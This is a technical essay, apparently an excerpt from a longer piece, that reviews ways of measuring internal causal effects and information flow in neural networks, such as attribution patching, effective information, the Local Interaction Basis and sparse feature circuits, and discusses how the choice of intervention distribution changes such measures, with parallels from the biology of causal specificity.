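Finite precision removes the infinities, but the limit it sets is still very high. *GILBO* (2018) puts it at 26 bits per dimension for an ordinary floating-point number. A layer of 1,000 units could then hold up to 26,000 bits, far more than needed to give every input in any data set its own state.

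Adding noise is a more useful change to the measure, because it makes the size of an effect matter. Without noise, the measure ignores size, for single units as well as for layers. Let z = b + 0.001h, where b and h are independent fair bits. Both have a gain of 1 bit for z, since the exact value of z reveals both, even though b changes z a thousand times as much. If z also has Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.1, the information flow from b is still almost 1 bit, but the flow from h is less than a ten-thousandth of a bit. Noise of this kind would screen out much weak interference without reference to the output.

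The result then depends on the amount of noise. Goldfeld and colleagues argue that the noise should be part of how the network operates, not something the analyst adds afterwards. They trained image classifiers with noise in every hidden unit. At a standard deviation of 0.1, the classifiers made about 50 errors on the validation set, the same as without noise, but at 0.5 they made about 2,200. Estimation also requires many samples. For one of their plots, the theoretical guarantee required 4 billion, although 4 million were enough in practice.

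Many networks are already trained with dropout, a form of noise that randomly switches units off. *Information Plane Analysis for Dropout Neural Networks* (2023) examines whether such multiplicative noise, which scales activations rather than shifting them as additive noise does, can keep the mutual information finite. An advantage of using dropout is that the network's designers chose the noise for reasons unrelated to the measurement. But networks normally run without dropout after training, so the measure would describe the network under training conditions.

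The simplest remedy is to set only part of the layer. The other units still vary with the input, and that variation takes the place of noise. This is why the units of the toy network could have different scores. Setting groups of units gives more detail. Setting h₁ and h₂ together has a gain of 0.81 bits, which is 0.19 more than the sum of their separate gains, because the effect of each on z₁ depends on the other. Which groups to set, and how often to use each value, is a separate choice that affects all these numbers.

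### Following a message instead

*Information Flow in Computational Systems* (Venkatesh, Dutta and Grover, 2019) develops another approach that doesn't need an output. It is meant for neuroscience experiments in which researchers show someone a stimulus and record the brain's response. The researchers choose a message M, such as the identity of a tool in a picture, and track which connections carry information about M at each step. Ay and Polani's information flow measures the effect of an intervention, but Venkatesh and colleagues avoid interventions because they want a measure that works on recordings alone.

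The obvious definition is that a connection carries the message if its signal has mutual information with M. They show why this fails. Let M and Z be independent fair bits. One unit sends a bit that is 1 when M and Z differ, and another sends Z. Neither signal says anything about M by itself, but a unit that receives both can work out M exactly. By the obvious definition, the message would vanish and then reappear. They therefore say that a connection E carries information about M if

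I(M; X(E) | X(E′)) > 0

for some set E′ of other connections at the same step, where X stands for the signals and E′ may be empty. With this definition, there is always an unbroken path from the input to any unit that sends out information about the message.

In *Can Information Flows Suggest Targets for Interventions in Neural Circuits?*, Venkatesh, Dutta and colleagues (2021) adapted the measure to artificial neural networks. They define the flow at a unit as the largest value of this conditional information over all sets of other units in the layer. For a connection, they multiply the flow at the sending unit by the absolute value of the connection's weight, and they acknowledge that this rule is heuristic.

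With a as the message, the toy network shows both ways this measure can differ from the effect of an intervention. The unit h₄ has a flow of 1 bit, the same as h₁, although nothing uses it. Multiplying by the weights corrects this, because all the outgoing weights of h₄ are zero. The unit h₂ only copies b, so it has no flow about a. But h₂ is a gate, and setting it to 0 stops all information about a from reaching z₁. Multiplying by the weights can't correct this, because the flow is already zero. Venkatesh and colleagues give general versions of both cases and conclude that experiments are needed to determine whether flow predicts the effect of an intervention. Their own pruning experiments found that it often does.

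Venkatesh, Dutta and Grover's *How else can we define Information Flow in Neural Circuits?* also considers an interventional definition, under which a connection carries information about a message M if changing M alone, with all other sources of randomness held fixed, could change the connection's signal. They prove that no purely observational measure can always agree with this definition and still guarantee an unbroken path. The proof again uses a random bit Z. A unit sends Z along one route, and along another it sends a bit that is 1 when M and Z differ. Swapping the two signals leaves their joint distribution with M unchanged, so an observational measure must count both routes or neither. The interventional definition counts only the second route, because changing M with Z held fixed changes only that signal.

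The interventional version can count a unit as relevant even when the network can't use what it carries. If the network keeps no copy of Z, the bit that compares M with Z still flips whenever M does, but no later unit can recover M from it. Venkatesh and colleagues say that such a path can have "no computational value whatsoever". The interventional version also counts h₄ in the toy network as relevant, because changing a changes h₄. Intervening on the message shows which units it reaches, but finding out whether the network uses h₄ requires setting h₄ itself and looking at what comes after it.

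## Measures of internal effect tried on neural networks

Since 2020, researchers have tried several ways of measuring effects inside trained networks. The methods differ in what they set, which later variable they measure, and how they calculate the effect. In most, the network's output still influences the scores, even when each step involves only the next layer.

### Randomising a whole layer

In *Examining the causal structures of deep neural networks using information theory*, Mattsson, Michaud and Hoel (2020) applied effective information, which is information flow under uniform interventions, to pairs of neighbouring layers. They set each unit in one layer to an independent random value and recorded the joint state of the next layer. The score depends on neither the data set nor the output.

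In the toy network, the score from the first layer to the second is 1.81 bits. The unit h₄ adds nothing to it, because setting h₄ independently of h₁ removes the correlation between them. Mattsson and colleagues also add up the information between each unit and each unit in the next layer, with the whole layer still random. This sum is 1.62 bits for the toy network, and the remaining 0.19 bits come from the joint effect of h₁ and h₂ on z₁. They use the difference between the score and the sum to measure how much a layer combines its inputs, but the difference can be negative. If two units in the next layer both copy the same bit, the sum counts that bit twice and the difference is −1 bit.

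The score depends on how the researchers sort activations into bins. For a single connection, they found that effective information rises with the weight, peaks, and then falls. With sigmoid units, which squash their input into the range from 0 to 1, the peak is at a weight of about 2.7, because a much larger weight pushes nearly all outputs close to 1. The researchers conclude that the causally strongest weights may not be the largest. But a sigmoid is invertible, so without bins the output would determine the input exactly at any nonzero weight. The peak occurs where the outputs spread most evenly over the bins. The curve had the same shape for 8 to 64 bins, but its height varied.

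The researchers then tracked the score during training, in three runs on each of two tasks, classifying irises and handwritten digits. It changed most while the error was falling fastest and stayed roughly flat once the networks began to overfit. Extra layers that didn't improve accuracy hardly changed in how well they transmitted random inputs. These patterns don't show that the score identifies which parts of a network matter.

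The main obstacle is the amount of computation required. To make the digit task manageable, the researchers shrank the images to 5 × 5 pixels, dropped half of the digits, and used hidden layers of six units. Even then they needed 10 million random samples. Six units with 8 bins each have 262,144 joint states, and every additional unit multiplies that number by 8, so the method can't handle a layer with hundreds of units.

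*On Causal Inference for Data-free Structured Pruning* (2021) adapted the measure to choose which neurons to remove from a network. It injects Gaussian noise only at the network's input and measures mutual information between layers as the noise passes through. The whole network needs only one injection, but the units inside are no longer independent. Although the input noise is an intervention, the mutual information between internal layers therefore measures association, and in the toy network h₄ would again score as high as h₁.

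### Estimating effects with gradients

The direct way to measure the effects of many components is to change one at a time and rerun the network. This soon becomes too expensive, since a language model can have hundreds of thousands of components and researchers need to test each on many inputs. The usual shortcut is a gradient, the rate at which a later quantity m changes as a component a changes. If a′ is the new value of the component, then

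effect of setting a to a′ ≈ (gradient of m with respect to a) · (a′ − a).

This method, called attribution patching, saves a lot of work because a backward pass, the procedure that computes gradients during training, gives the gradient of m with respect to every earlier component at once (Marks, Rager and colleagues, 2024, *Sparse Feature Circuits*). If the new values come from a second input, two forward passes and one backward pass are enough to estimate the effects of all components.

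The estimate assumes that m keeps changing at the same rate from a to a′. Suppose a later unit equals a − 1 when a is above 1 and 0 otherwise. Changing a from 0 to 3 raises the later unit from 0 to 2, but the gradient at a = 0 is zero, so the estimated effect is zero. Changing a from 3 to 0 lowers the later unit by 2, but the gradient at a = 3 is 1, so the estimate is −3.

Integrated gradients reduce this error by averaging the gradient at several points between the two values. With ten evenly spaced points from 3 down to 0.3, the gradient is 1 at seven of them and 0 at the other three. The average is 0.7 and the estimate is 0.7 × 3 = 2.1, close to the true value of 2. (The formula printed by Marks and colleagues adds the gradients without dividing by the number of points.)

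Marks and colleagues compared attribution patching with real interventions on Pythia-70M, a small language model. The estimates were accurate for most components but too low in the earliest layers. Integrated gradients were much more accurate there, so the researchers used them for their main results. The extra computation grows with the number of points at which the gradient is evaluated and with the depth of the network, because components that affect each other need separate passes.

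The quantity m can be an internal feature or the output, but each backward pass gives the gradient of only one number. One pass is enough for an output score, which is a single number. The next layer's state in even a small language model consists of hundreds of numbers at every position in the text, so computing gradients for all of them takes many passes. This is a practical reason why methods that are mostly about internal effects often still use the output.

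### Directions that affect the next layer

In *The Local Interaction Basis*, Bushnaq, Heimersheim and colleagues (2024) used gradients to look for the directions in a layer's activations that matter to later layers. A direction is a weighted combination of units. The standard way to choose directions is principal component analysis (PCA), which ranks them by how much the activations vary along them. PCA will keep a direction along which activations vary a lot even if no later layer depends on it.

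The Local Interaction Basis (LIB) first drops directions in which the activations hardly vary and rescales the others to have equal variance. Then it computes the gradient of every feature in the next layer with respect to every remaining direction, on every input. It drops directions with almost no effect on those features and scales the others by the size of their effect.

LIB starts at the last layer and works backwards, so the target at each layer is whatever it kept at the following one. Suppose z₁ in the toy network is the product of h₁ and h₂, which equals AND for bits but has a gradient. LIB first drops z₂, because the output doesn't depend on it. It then drops h₃, which affects nothing that remains, even though h₃ completely determines z₂. Relevance therefore depends on the output at every layer, although only the first step uses the output directly. Bushnaq and colleagues also tried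 computing every gradient with respect to the final layer, and report similar results. Starting the procedure at a middle layer would make that layer the target instead.

LIB also gives h₁ and h₄ equal weight in every feature it can find, although only h₁ has an effect. The two units are equal on every input, so the difference between them never varies, and LIB's first step keeps only directions that vary in the data. Setting h₄ separately would reveal that it has no effect, but the first step rules this out.

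Bushnaq and colleagues measured the effect of one feature on another in the next layer using integrated gradients, scaling the first feature from zero to its actual value. They took the root mean square of these effects over the data so that positive and negative effects wouldn't cancel. They checked the resulting graph by removing its weakest connections and measuring how the network's accuracy or loss changed, so the check also depends on the network's output.

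The method worked fairly well on small networks. In five transformers trained to add numbers modulo 113, the researchers judged about 14 of the PCA features in the middle layer to be irrelevant, compared with 3 of the LIB features. In an image classifier with two hidden layers of 60 units, LIB always needed fewer connections than PCA to preserve accuracy, and 25 between each pair of layers were enough. LIB also found a single direction in each layer that separated animals from vehicles. Setting the value along this direction in one layer to its average for the correct category raised the classifier's accuracy from 47.6% to 54.6%. This shows that later layers use the direction as expected, though some improvement is unsurprising because the edit gives the network part of the right answer.

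The benefits mostly disappeared on language models. In GPT2-small, removing 80% to 95% of the connections in a layer raised the loss by no more than 0.1 with either LIB or PCA. LIB had only a slight advantage, and the results were noisy. The researchers could interpret the first four LIB directions, which tracked the position in the text, but found the others no easier to understand than PCA directions. In TinyStories-1M, a much smaller model, LIB consistently needed fewer connections than PCA, which may be because the researchers could use more data.

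Bushnaq and colleagues suspect that the method failed because it allows no more features than a layer has dimensions. If a language model represents many more features than that, each direction will mix several of them, whichever directions are chosen. The problem would then be the limit on the number of features, not the use of the next layer as a target. The experiments don't test this explanation directly.

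### Effects between learned features

Marks and colleagues avoided this limit by using sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder is a small network trained to approximate each activation as a sum of a few features chosen from a much larger set, in this case 64 features for each dimension of the activation. These sums missed between 1% and 15% of the variance in the activations, so the researchers kept the missing part as an extra component in their graphs.

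They tested whether Pythia-70M chooses the right verb form, for example after "The teacher" or "The teachers". The output score m is the difference between the log probabilities of two verb forms. To estimate how much a feature u affects m through a later feature d, they multiply three quantities:

(gradient of m with respect to d) · (gradient of d with respect to u) · (u′ − u).

The last two quantities together estimate how much d changes when someone sets u to u′, which is an effect on an internal target. The first weights this change by how much d matters to the output. In the toy network, the connection from h₃ to z₂ would have a large internal effect but score zero, because this weighting would be zero. Leaving out the first gradient gives a score that doesn't use the output. It would also lose the computational advantage, since multiplying by that gradient first reduces d to a single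 number.

In their main results, Marks and colleagues also measured effects on the output. They replaced everything outside a chosen set of features with average values and measured how much of the model's task performance remained. Counting from the third layer up, fewer than 100 features and error components preserved most of the performance, whereas about 1,500 neurons were needed to preserve half. Removing the error components for the running sum that passes between layers severely damaged performance, so the learned features alone don't explain the model's behaviour. The paper's detailed example has 86 components, few enough for a person to read, but it preserves only 21% of performance.

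Ranking features by their effect on the output is useful for changing behaviour. In another experiment, a classifier of professions had learned to rely on gender, because gender perfectly predicted profession in its training data. A person looked through the features with the largest effects on the output and removed those that seemed irrelevant to the task. Removing features that affected only internal variables would not have helped. On balanced data, accuracy at predicting profession rose from 62% to 88.5%, while accuracy at predicting gender fell from 87% to 54%, close to chance.

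Anthropic researchers extended this approach to larger models in 2025 with attribution graphs. They replaced part of each layer with a transcoder, which has features like those of a sparse autoencoder but learns to predict a layer's output from its input. A connection in the graph measures how much one active feature contributes to the input of a later one. With attention held fixed, these contributions add up, so the researchers could calculate them without a gradient approximation. However, the replacement introduces error because it doesn't reproduce the original network exactly. The researchers then pruned the graph, keeping the features that most influence the predicted token.

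### When later layers compensate

*The Hydra Effect* demonstrates self-repair in a 7-billion-parameter language model, using factual prompts such as which sport a named athlete plays. It compares two measures of how much a layer matters to the model's preferred answer. The first is the layer's direct contribution, found by passing its output straight to the model's final step. The second is the total effect of replacing that output with the layer's output on one of 15 other prompts.

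The total effect of replacing a layer was smaller than the layer's direct contribution for most prompts and layers, and the two measures correlated poorly except in late layers. This was surprising because replacing a layer should also disrupt the layers that depend on it, making the total effect at least as large as the direct contribution. To find out why, the researchers replaced one layer and measured the direct contributions of all the layers after it. When they replaced the attention part of layer 18, for example, the attention part of layer 20 contributed more to the answer, while the contributions of the other attention layers hardly changed. Later layers that normally counteract the answer also counteracted it less.

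The researchers call their individual examples largely anecdotal, but then analyse the whole data set. Their measure also shows only part of the internal response, because they measure the outputs of later layers only by their contribution to one answer. Layer 20 might restore just that contribution, or it might also restore other features that layer 18 normally provides. An internal target would help distinguish these possibilities.

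More recent work suggests that layers also counteract each other without any intervention. In *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) studied what each transformer layer adds to the running sum. In five of the seven model families they tested, including Llama 3 and Gemma, each layer's contribution tended to partly oppose the previous layer's. The average cosine similarity between neighbouring contributions was about −0.2, where −1 would mean exactly opposite. For random directions in a space with 4,096 dimensions, the similarity would rarely differ from zero by more than about 0.03. The effect was absent from early checkpoints of the OLMo models and grew during training. GPT-2 and Microsoft's Phi models did not show it.

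Opposite contributions could still be due to a common cause, since both layers depend on the same text. To test this, Patrawala and colleagues multiplied one layer's contribution by a factor between 0 and 2 in the input to the next layer, and measured what the next layer added in response. The next layer's opposition grew almost in proportion to the factor. When the factor was 0, which removes the contribution, the next layer often added something in the same direction as the missing contribution, most strongly in early layers. This is similar to self-repair, and they caution that it may have a separate cause. The test measures an internal effect without using the network's output.

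They then used gradients to find which parts of a contribution the next layer opposes. They looked for directions in which a small change Δ to a layer's input makes the layer add a multiple λ of the same change. Because a layer's contribution is added to its input, the resulting change is Δ + λΔ.

| λ | Change in what the next layer adds | Change that remains after it |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | −Δ | 0 |
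| 0 | 0 | Δ |
| 0.5 | 0.5Δ | 1.5Δ |

In pairs of layers that opposed each other, the λ values for the strongest directions in the earlier layer's contribution clustered around −1 and 0.5. The next layer therefore cancelled some of what it received and strengthened some of the rest. In other pairs, most λ values were near 0.

These results show that "the effect on the next layer" can mean the effect on what that layer adds or on the complete state after it. A direction with λ = −1 has a large effect on what the layer adds and one with λ = 0 has none, but the order is reversed for the complete state. The complete state is still the safer target for screening, provided it covers every position in the text, because attention can carry the change to later positions before the layer cancels it.

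λ measures only the part of the response that lies along the original direction, so it can't distinguish rotation from erasure. Take a layer with two dimensions that responds to the change (1, 0) by adding (−1, 1), and to (0, 1) by adding (−1, −1). The resulting changes are (0, 1) and (−1, 0), so the layer has rotated its input by 90 degrees and lost nothing. Yet the method gives λ = −1 in every direction, the same value it would give if the layer cancelled every change. Information flow to the next state would distinguish the two cases, and would be worth measuring before concluding that a layer has deleted a feature.

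Patrawala and colleagues suggest that one layer produces several candidate features and the next, which has more context, removes the wrong ones. At the end of "1,808,202", a layer might produce features for "hundred", "thousand" and "million", and the next might keep only "million". They did not test this hypothesis directly. If it is right, many features with large effects on the next layer exist only briefly, and a high score for internal effect would partly reflect their removal. They note that features that can act on several later layers, like those in attribution graphs, could represent both a candidate and its removal.

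### Predicting effects from observation

Measuring information flow by observation alone would take much less work than intervening, if it predicted the same effects. Venkatesh and colleagues tested this on small classifiers by following two messages through each network. One was the correct label and the other was an attribute the network should ignore, such as sex when predicting whether someone's income is above $50,000. They scored each connection by its weighted information flow, then removed the connections one at a time and measured the change in the output's accuracy and in its bias, meaning how much the output reveals about the attribute.

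The table gives the correlation between a connection's score and the change in the output when that connection is removed, for each layer of connections in order. The expected correlation is negative, because removing a connection with a higher score should reduce accuracy or bias more.

| Task | Hidden layers | Label and accuracy | Attribute and bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic data | 1 | −0.35, −0.20 | −0.47, −0.03 |
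| Income | 1 | −0.77, −0.11 | −0.52, −0.18 |
| Income | 2 | −0.57, −0.51, −0.04 | −0.62, −0.48, −0.10 |
| Digits | 5 | −0.12, −0.19, −0.11, −0.02, +0.03 | −0.04, −0.09, −0.04, +0.03, +0.12 |

The score explains at most about 60% of the variation in the effect (0.77²), and no more than 4% in the digit network. Some of the correlation may come from the size of the weights alone, since removing a large weight tends to have a larger effect than removing a small one, whatever information it carries.

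Venkatesh and colleagues attribute the weak results to redundancy. The classifiers have two output units for a yes-or-no answer, so when a connection to one is missing, the other still provides the answer. In the deeper network, a single connection rarely matters much. Another reason could be that, for the digits, they estimated information with a fast method based on correlations, which had given erratic results on the synthetic data.

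The scores were more useful for choosing groups of connections. On the synthetic data, the researchers gradually weakened the connections that carried the most information about the attribute relative to the label. This reduced bias by almost 10 percentage points and accuracy by only 2. In one of the income networks, weakening connections at random gave a worse trade-off than weakening those chosen by score.

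This would be a better test if it also compared the scores with effects on the next layer. A connection may carry a lot of information and strongly affect the next layer while a second route provides the same information to the output. The experiment counts this as a failed prediction, even though the score correctly identified an effect on the next layer. The added comparison would show how much of the failure is due to redundancy later in the network.

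### Learning a summary of a trained network

The measures above score components, directions or connections, whereas a CIB would also group a component's states. None of these studies ran a CIB on a trained network, and there may not yet be a published run on a trained language model.

The closest recent work, *Unsupervised Causal Abstractions Discovery* (Saulus, Lacoste-Julien and Sridhar, 2026), learns summaries differently, using recordings of neurons without a target or interventions. It assumes that variables such as neurons affect each other only through a small number of hidden factors, so neurons with the same causes and effects belong together. The researchers prove that the factors form a valid simpler causal model if this assumption holds. Recovering the right factors also requires each one to have some neurons that affect only that factor and some that only that factor affects.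 They tested the method on simulated systems and examined what it learned from a network trained on arithmetic, though only qualitatively.

Saulus and colleagues contrast their approach with a 2024 method by Kekić and colleagues, which does start from a chosen target variable and uses data from interventions to build a simpler causal model around it. This target is closer to a relevance variable, though the method's interventions shift variables by some amount rather than setting them to fixed values.

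A small CIB experiment on a language model looks feasible. One could divide the range of a single learned feature into 16 levels, set the feature to each level on a thousand inputs, and record the value of a later feature, also divided into a few levels. This would take 16,000 partial runs of the model and give the table of effects that the CIB requires. The resulting encoder would be the same size as the largest one that Simoes and colleagues tested. The encoder could show, for example, that the later feature responds only to whether the earlier one is above some threshold, which a single score for the strength of the effect would not show.

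## Choosing which variables to set, to which values, and how often

Suppose that a feature has 16 levels, that only the top level affects a later feature, and that the top level occurs in one input out of 1,000. An experiment that sets each level equally often would set the top level about 60 times as often as it normally occurs. The mechanism is the same at either frequency, but the relevance in bits is very different. A claim that one feature is relevant to another is therefore incomplete without both an intervention family and a target.

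### Three ways to weight the same values

In this example, two components are each the only cause of their own binary target. Component A has 16 states, only one of which turns its target on. Component B is a single bit, which its target copies with a 10% error rate. In natural data, B is 0 and 1 equally often, and A's activating state occurs once in 1,000 cases. The table gives the information flow from each component to its target, in bits.

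| Intervention distribution | A | B | Ranked first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 0.34 | 0.53 | B |
| Natural frequencies | 0.01 | 0.53 | B |
| The one that maximises information flow | 1 | 0.53 | A |

A determines its target completely, so its information flow equals the target's entropy while someone is setting A. With uniform interventions, the target is on 1/16 of the time, which gives 0.34 bits. With natural frequencies, the target is almost always off, so its entropy is very low.

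The maximum in the last row is called the channel capacity, because it is the most information a sender could pass through a noisy channel per use. For A, reaching it means choosing the special state half the time. Researchers who study artificial agents measure an agent's control over its surroundings by its "empowerment", the capacity from its actions to its later sensor readings.

The usual way to find the capacity is the Blahut–Arimoto algorithm. It starts from a distribution that gives every value some weight. It multiplies the probability of each value x by 2^D, where D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, in bits, between the target's distribution when someone sets x and its average distribution under the current probabilities. It then rescales the probabilities to sum to one and repeats. For A, starting from uniform weights, D is 4 bits for the special state, so its probability is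 multiplied by 16, while the probability of each ordinary state is multiplied by 16/15. After rescaling, the special state has probability 1/2 and the 15 ordinary states share the other 1/2, so in this case the algorithm finishes in one step.

Which ranking to use depends on the question. Someone who wants to control a target should prefer A, which gives complete control, to B, which fails one time in ten. Someone who wants to know how much variation a component produces in the data should use the natural frequencies, under which A produces hardly any. It's less clear which question the uniform ranking suits, though it is often the default.

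Dividing the information flow by the entropy of the target would change the ranking again. A would then score 100% under all three distributions, and B 53%. But a component would also score 100% if it fully controlled a target that almost never changes, which seems too high if the aim is to find what produces most of the variation.

Causal information gain is less sensitive to the intervention distribution in this example, but only because it depends on the natural data instead. Setting A removes all uncertainty about its target, so the causal entropy is zero and the gain equals the target's natural entropy, 0.01 bits. This holds for any intervention distribution, so choosing uniform interventions doesn't remove the dependence on the data.

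### Actual and potential variation

Philosophers of biology encountered this problem when they asked whether genes have a special role in making proteins. A cell needs thousands of things to make a protein, and most of them count as causes because changing them would change the result. In 2010, James Woodward suggested that some causes are more specific than others. For example, a dimmer can set a lamp to many levels of brightness, while an ordinary switch can only turn it on or off. In the ideal case, each state of the cause produces a different state of the effect.

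In *Measuring Causal Specificity*, Griffiths, Pocheville and colleagues (2015) proposed an information-theoretic measure of causal specificity. They argued that specificity is not well defined without a probability distribution over the states of the cause.

A toy model from this work, which Griffiths (2017) uses in *Genetic, epigenetic and exogenetic information in development and evolution*, shows why. A cell copies a DNA sequence into RNA only if an enzyme, RNA polymerase, is present. If every state is equally likely, the enzyme has a specificity of 1 bit for the RNA. DNA with n possible sequences has a specificity of ½ log₂ n bits, because the sequence matters only in the half of cases where the enzyme is present. DNA is therefore more specific than the enzyme when n is greater than 4.

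This threshold depends on how often the enzyme is present. If it is present only 1% of the time, the enzyme's specificity falls to 0.08 bits and DNA's falls to 0.01 log₂ n, so DNA ranks first only if there are more than about 270 possible sequences. One variable's score can therefore depend on how often someone sets another.

The dispute is about which states to count. One option is to count every state that the cause could take, and another is to count only the states it takes in some actual population. Weber, in *Which Kind of Causal Specificity Matters Biologically?*, compares the two using a fruit-fly gene called DSCAM. Cells can cut and rejoin the RNA copy of this gene in 38,016 ways, a process called splicing, and each way can lead to a different protein. The neurons in a fly's brain differ in their splicing but have the same DNA. Griffiths and colleagues therefore gave splicing 15.2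 bits and DNA 0. But if one counts every possible sequence for a protein of 333 amino acids, DNA has about 1,439 bits. (Weber prints 1,441.6.)

Weber objects to both options. Counting actual states makes the result depend heavily on the choice of population, and it needs data that are often missing. Griffiths and colleagues didn't know how often each splicing variant occurs, so they treated all variants as equally likely. Their figure of 15.2 bits doesn't describe an actual population.

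Counting every possible state means including some strange interventions that are physically possible but that cells don't perform. Molecules called tRNAs, for example, match each part of an RNA message to an amino acid. If someone could change this matching after every step, they could make any protein from any message, and tRNA would be as specific as DNA.

Weber instead proposes counting the states that "biologically normal" interventions could produce. An intervention is biologically normal if natural processes could make the change with a non-negligible probability and the rest of the organism would keep working normally. Changing two amino acids in a protein of 333 would meet this standard, and Weber calculates that such changes give DNA 24.4 bits, well above the figure for splicing.

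This excludes the strange cases, but the calculation still treats all the double changes as equally likely. If 1% of the copies of a gene carried one of these changes and the rest were identical, weighting by frequency would give DNA about 0.3 bits, far less than splicing. Weber's criterion determines which states to include, but the ranking also depends on the weight given to each.

*Causal Specificity, Biological Possibility and Non-parity about Genetic Causes* (Weber, 2017) replaces biological normality with degrees of biological possibility. One genome is more accessible from another if getting there takes fewer edits, or edits of a kind that counts for less. This could provide weights for the values as well as their range, but someone has to choose how much each kind of edit counts.

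Similar options exist for a neural network. The actual states of a unit are its activations on some data set, and its possible states are all the numbers it could hold. Weber's middle option would correspond to the activations that realistic inputs could produce, including inputs not in the data set. This range seems sensible for many purposes, though it can be hard to determine.

### When specificity is zero

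In *Biological Information, causality and specificity*, Stotz and Griffiths claim that a cause has a specificity above zero whenever at least two of its values have different effects. This claim seems to conflict with the zero-gain example that Simoes and colleagues give against a similar claim by Pocheville, Griffiths and Stotz.

The two sides may be talking about different quantities. Griffiths's 2017 formula is a mutual information between the setting of the cause and the resulting effect, which is an information flow. The claim is correct for information flow as long as every value has some weight. Weber describes specificity as the difference in the effect's entropy before and after an intervention, which is the gain. Simoes and colleagues are right about the gain.

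Every value must have some weight for zero information flow to imply no effect. Ay and Polani's proof, as printed, requires non-zero probabilities only for the settings of the variables held fixed, but the values of the cause need them too. For example, a unit that is always 0 in natural data has zero information flow under natural frequencies, even if setting it to 1 would change everything after it.

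Specificity is ambiguous in another way, because the term can refer to at least two concepts. In *Variation of information as a measure of one-to-one causal specificity*, Bourrat argues that existing information measures have mostly captured only one of them. The variation of information, which is zero when two variables determine each other, is meant to capture the other. With uniform interventions, it is 3.66 bits between A and its target and 0.94 bits between B and its target, so B is closer to a one-to-one relation. The value for A is high because 15 of its states have the same effect. But if an experimenter uses only the special state and one ordinary state, the variation of information for A is zero, so this measure also depends on the intervention distribution.

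### Objections to uniform interventions

Uniform interventions make effective information easier to compare between two networks, because a difference in scores can't come from a difference in how often their inputs produce each state. They can also reveal components that could matter but rarely act. For example, a smoke detector that has never gone off has no information flow under natural frequencies, even though it would matter in a fire.

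The obvious objection to uniform interventions is that they give weight to states that hardly ever occur. Defenders can reply that effective information measures potential rather than actual variation in a mechanism, so the frequency of its inputs is irrelevant. This reply is reasonable, but it doesn't explain why potential states should have equal weights.

The weights also depend on how a researcher divides up the states. If the researcher records A's 15 ordinary states as a single "off" state, uniform interventions give A a score of 1 bit instead of 0.34, although neither A nor its target has changed. Erik Hoel, who helped develop effective information, treats such an increase as a real feature of the system, called causal emergence. On this view, a coarser description can be a better causal model than a detailed one.

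The coarser description of A scores higher because it gives the special state a weight of one half instead of one sixteenth. It doesn't add any control, since the capacity is 1 bit under both descriptions. Merging states can't raise the capacity, because an experimenter can do anything with the detailed states that they could do with the merged ones. The coarser description is still more convenient, since it leaves out differences that have no effect.

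For a continuous variable, whether a distribution is uniform depends on the scale used. Suppose a unit's activation h lies between 1 and 100, and a later unit turns on when h is above 10. If an experimenter chooses h uniformly, the later unit is on 91% of the time and the information flow is 0.44 bits. If the experimenter instead chooses log₁₀ h uniformly between 0 and 2, the network and threshold stay the same, but the later unit is on half the time and the information flow is 1 bit.

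The result also depends on the range of values. If h can go up to 1,000, uniform interventions on h give only 0.07 bits. A unit with no upper limit has no uniform distribution, so someone has to choose a maximum.

One possible reply is that a network has natural units, namely the numbers that the next layer adds together. This rules out taking logarithms in the example, if the next layer uses h itself. Doubling every activation and halving the weights applied to it also makes no difference, as long as the range is doubled too. However, researchers can often choose where to intervene, such as before or after a unit's activation function. A uniform distribution before a sigmoid is not uniform after it, even though the sigmoid is invertible and both interventions set the same unit.

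Natural frequencies avoid this problem, because the distributions of h and log h describe the same cases. Capacity also avoids it in this example, because it is the maximum over all distributions, which is 1 bit for both h and log h. But if the target records the exact value of h, the capacity is infinite. Adding noise to the target makes the capacity finite only if there is some limit on h. Engineers often limit the average of h², which is not the same as limiting the average of (log h)².

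Ranking components by capacity also has the drawback that each component is scored under the distribution of settings that gives it the highest score. A component that has a large effect only in extremely rare states can therefore score as highly as one that has a large effect all the time. That distribution also varies across components and targets, so no single way of setting the components produces the whole ranking.

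### What the weights can and cannot change

The definition of a causal class doesn't depend on an intervention distribution, so at full control the causal bottleneck recovers the same classes under any distribution that gives every value positive probability.

A distribution that maximises information flow can leave out some values of X. Suppose three values of X turn the target on with probabilities 0, 0.5 and 1. The capacity is 1 bit, and reaching it requires choosing the first and last values half the time each and never the middle one. With these weights, a bottleneck can merge the middle value with either of the others without losing any measured control, even though all three have different effects.

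The weights matter much more when the summary has to lose some control over the target. Suppose x₁, x₂ and x₃ turn the target on with probabilities of 0.1, 0.5 and 0.8, but the summary T has only two states, so two of the values must share a state. The table shows how much control each merge loses, in bits, with equal weights and with weights of 2%, 49% and 49%.

| Values merged | Loss with equal weights | Loss when x₁ has a weight of 2% |
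|---|---|---|
| x₁ and x₂ | 0.10 | 0.01 |
| x₂ and x₃ | 0.05 | 0.07 |
| x₁ and x₃ | 0.26 | 0.03 |

The best summary keeps x₁ separate when the weights are equal, because x₁ has the most distinctive effect. With the unequal weights, it merges x₁ with x₂, because x₁ is too rare for the resulting error to matter much. A researcher who used natural frequencies could not tell from this summary that x₁ nearly always turns the target off.

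Simoes and colleagues measure compression with natural frequencies but measure control with a uniform prior, so keeping a rare value adds few bits to a summary. For component A, a summary that records only whether A is in its special state contains 0.01 bits, because that state is rare in the data. It provides 0.34 bits more control than a constant summary, because uniform interventions choose that state one time in 16. The summary is therefore better than a constant for any β above about 0.03, whereas the usual threshold for a deterministic target is 1.

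The effect is reversed for common values. If A were in its special state half the time in natural data, the same summary would take up 1 bit and still give 0.34 bits of control, so it would be worth keeping only if β were above about 3. When a researcher compares summaries of different components at the same β, the result may therefore depend as much on how common the components' states are as on how strong their effects are.

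Using two distributions can be reasonable, because someone might want a short code for the states a system normally produces but plan to intervene on it in a different way. Simoes and colleagues (2023) take the intervention distribution to describe the interventions a person intends to carry out. On that view, a uniform prior is right for someone who plans to use every value equally often. A researcher who wants to understand the network but doesn't plan to control it can't choose a distribution this way.

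In *Building compressed causal models of the world* (2024), the best level of detail similarly depends on an agent's decisions. Its theory predicts that people will prefer a compressed causal model only when the information it leaves out would not affect the decisions they expect to make. The preferences of 2,364 participants in six studies fitted this prediction. These results don't prove that people choose causal models well, but they support the idea that a purpose can supply the weights.

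### Setting several variables at once

The intervention family also specifies which variables the experimenter sets together. In the earlier OR gate example, units a and b both copy a fair input bit, and unit c is 1 if either a or b is 1, so zeroing only a or only b doesn't change c. The table shows the effects other interventions would have.

| Intervention | Information flow to c | Causal information gain for c |
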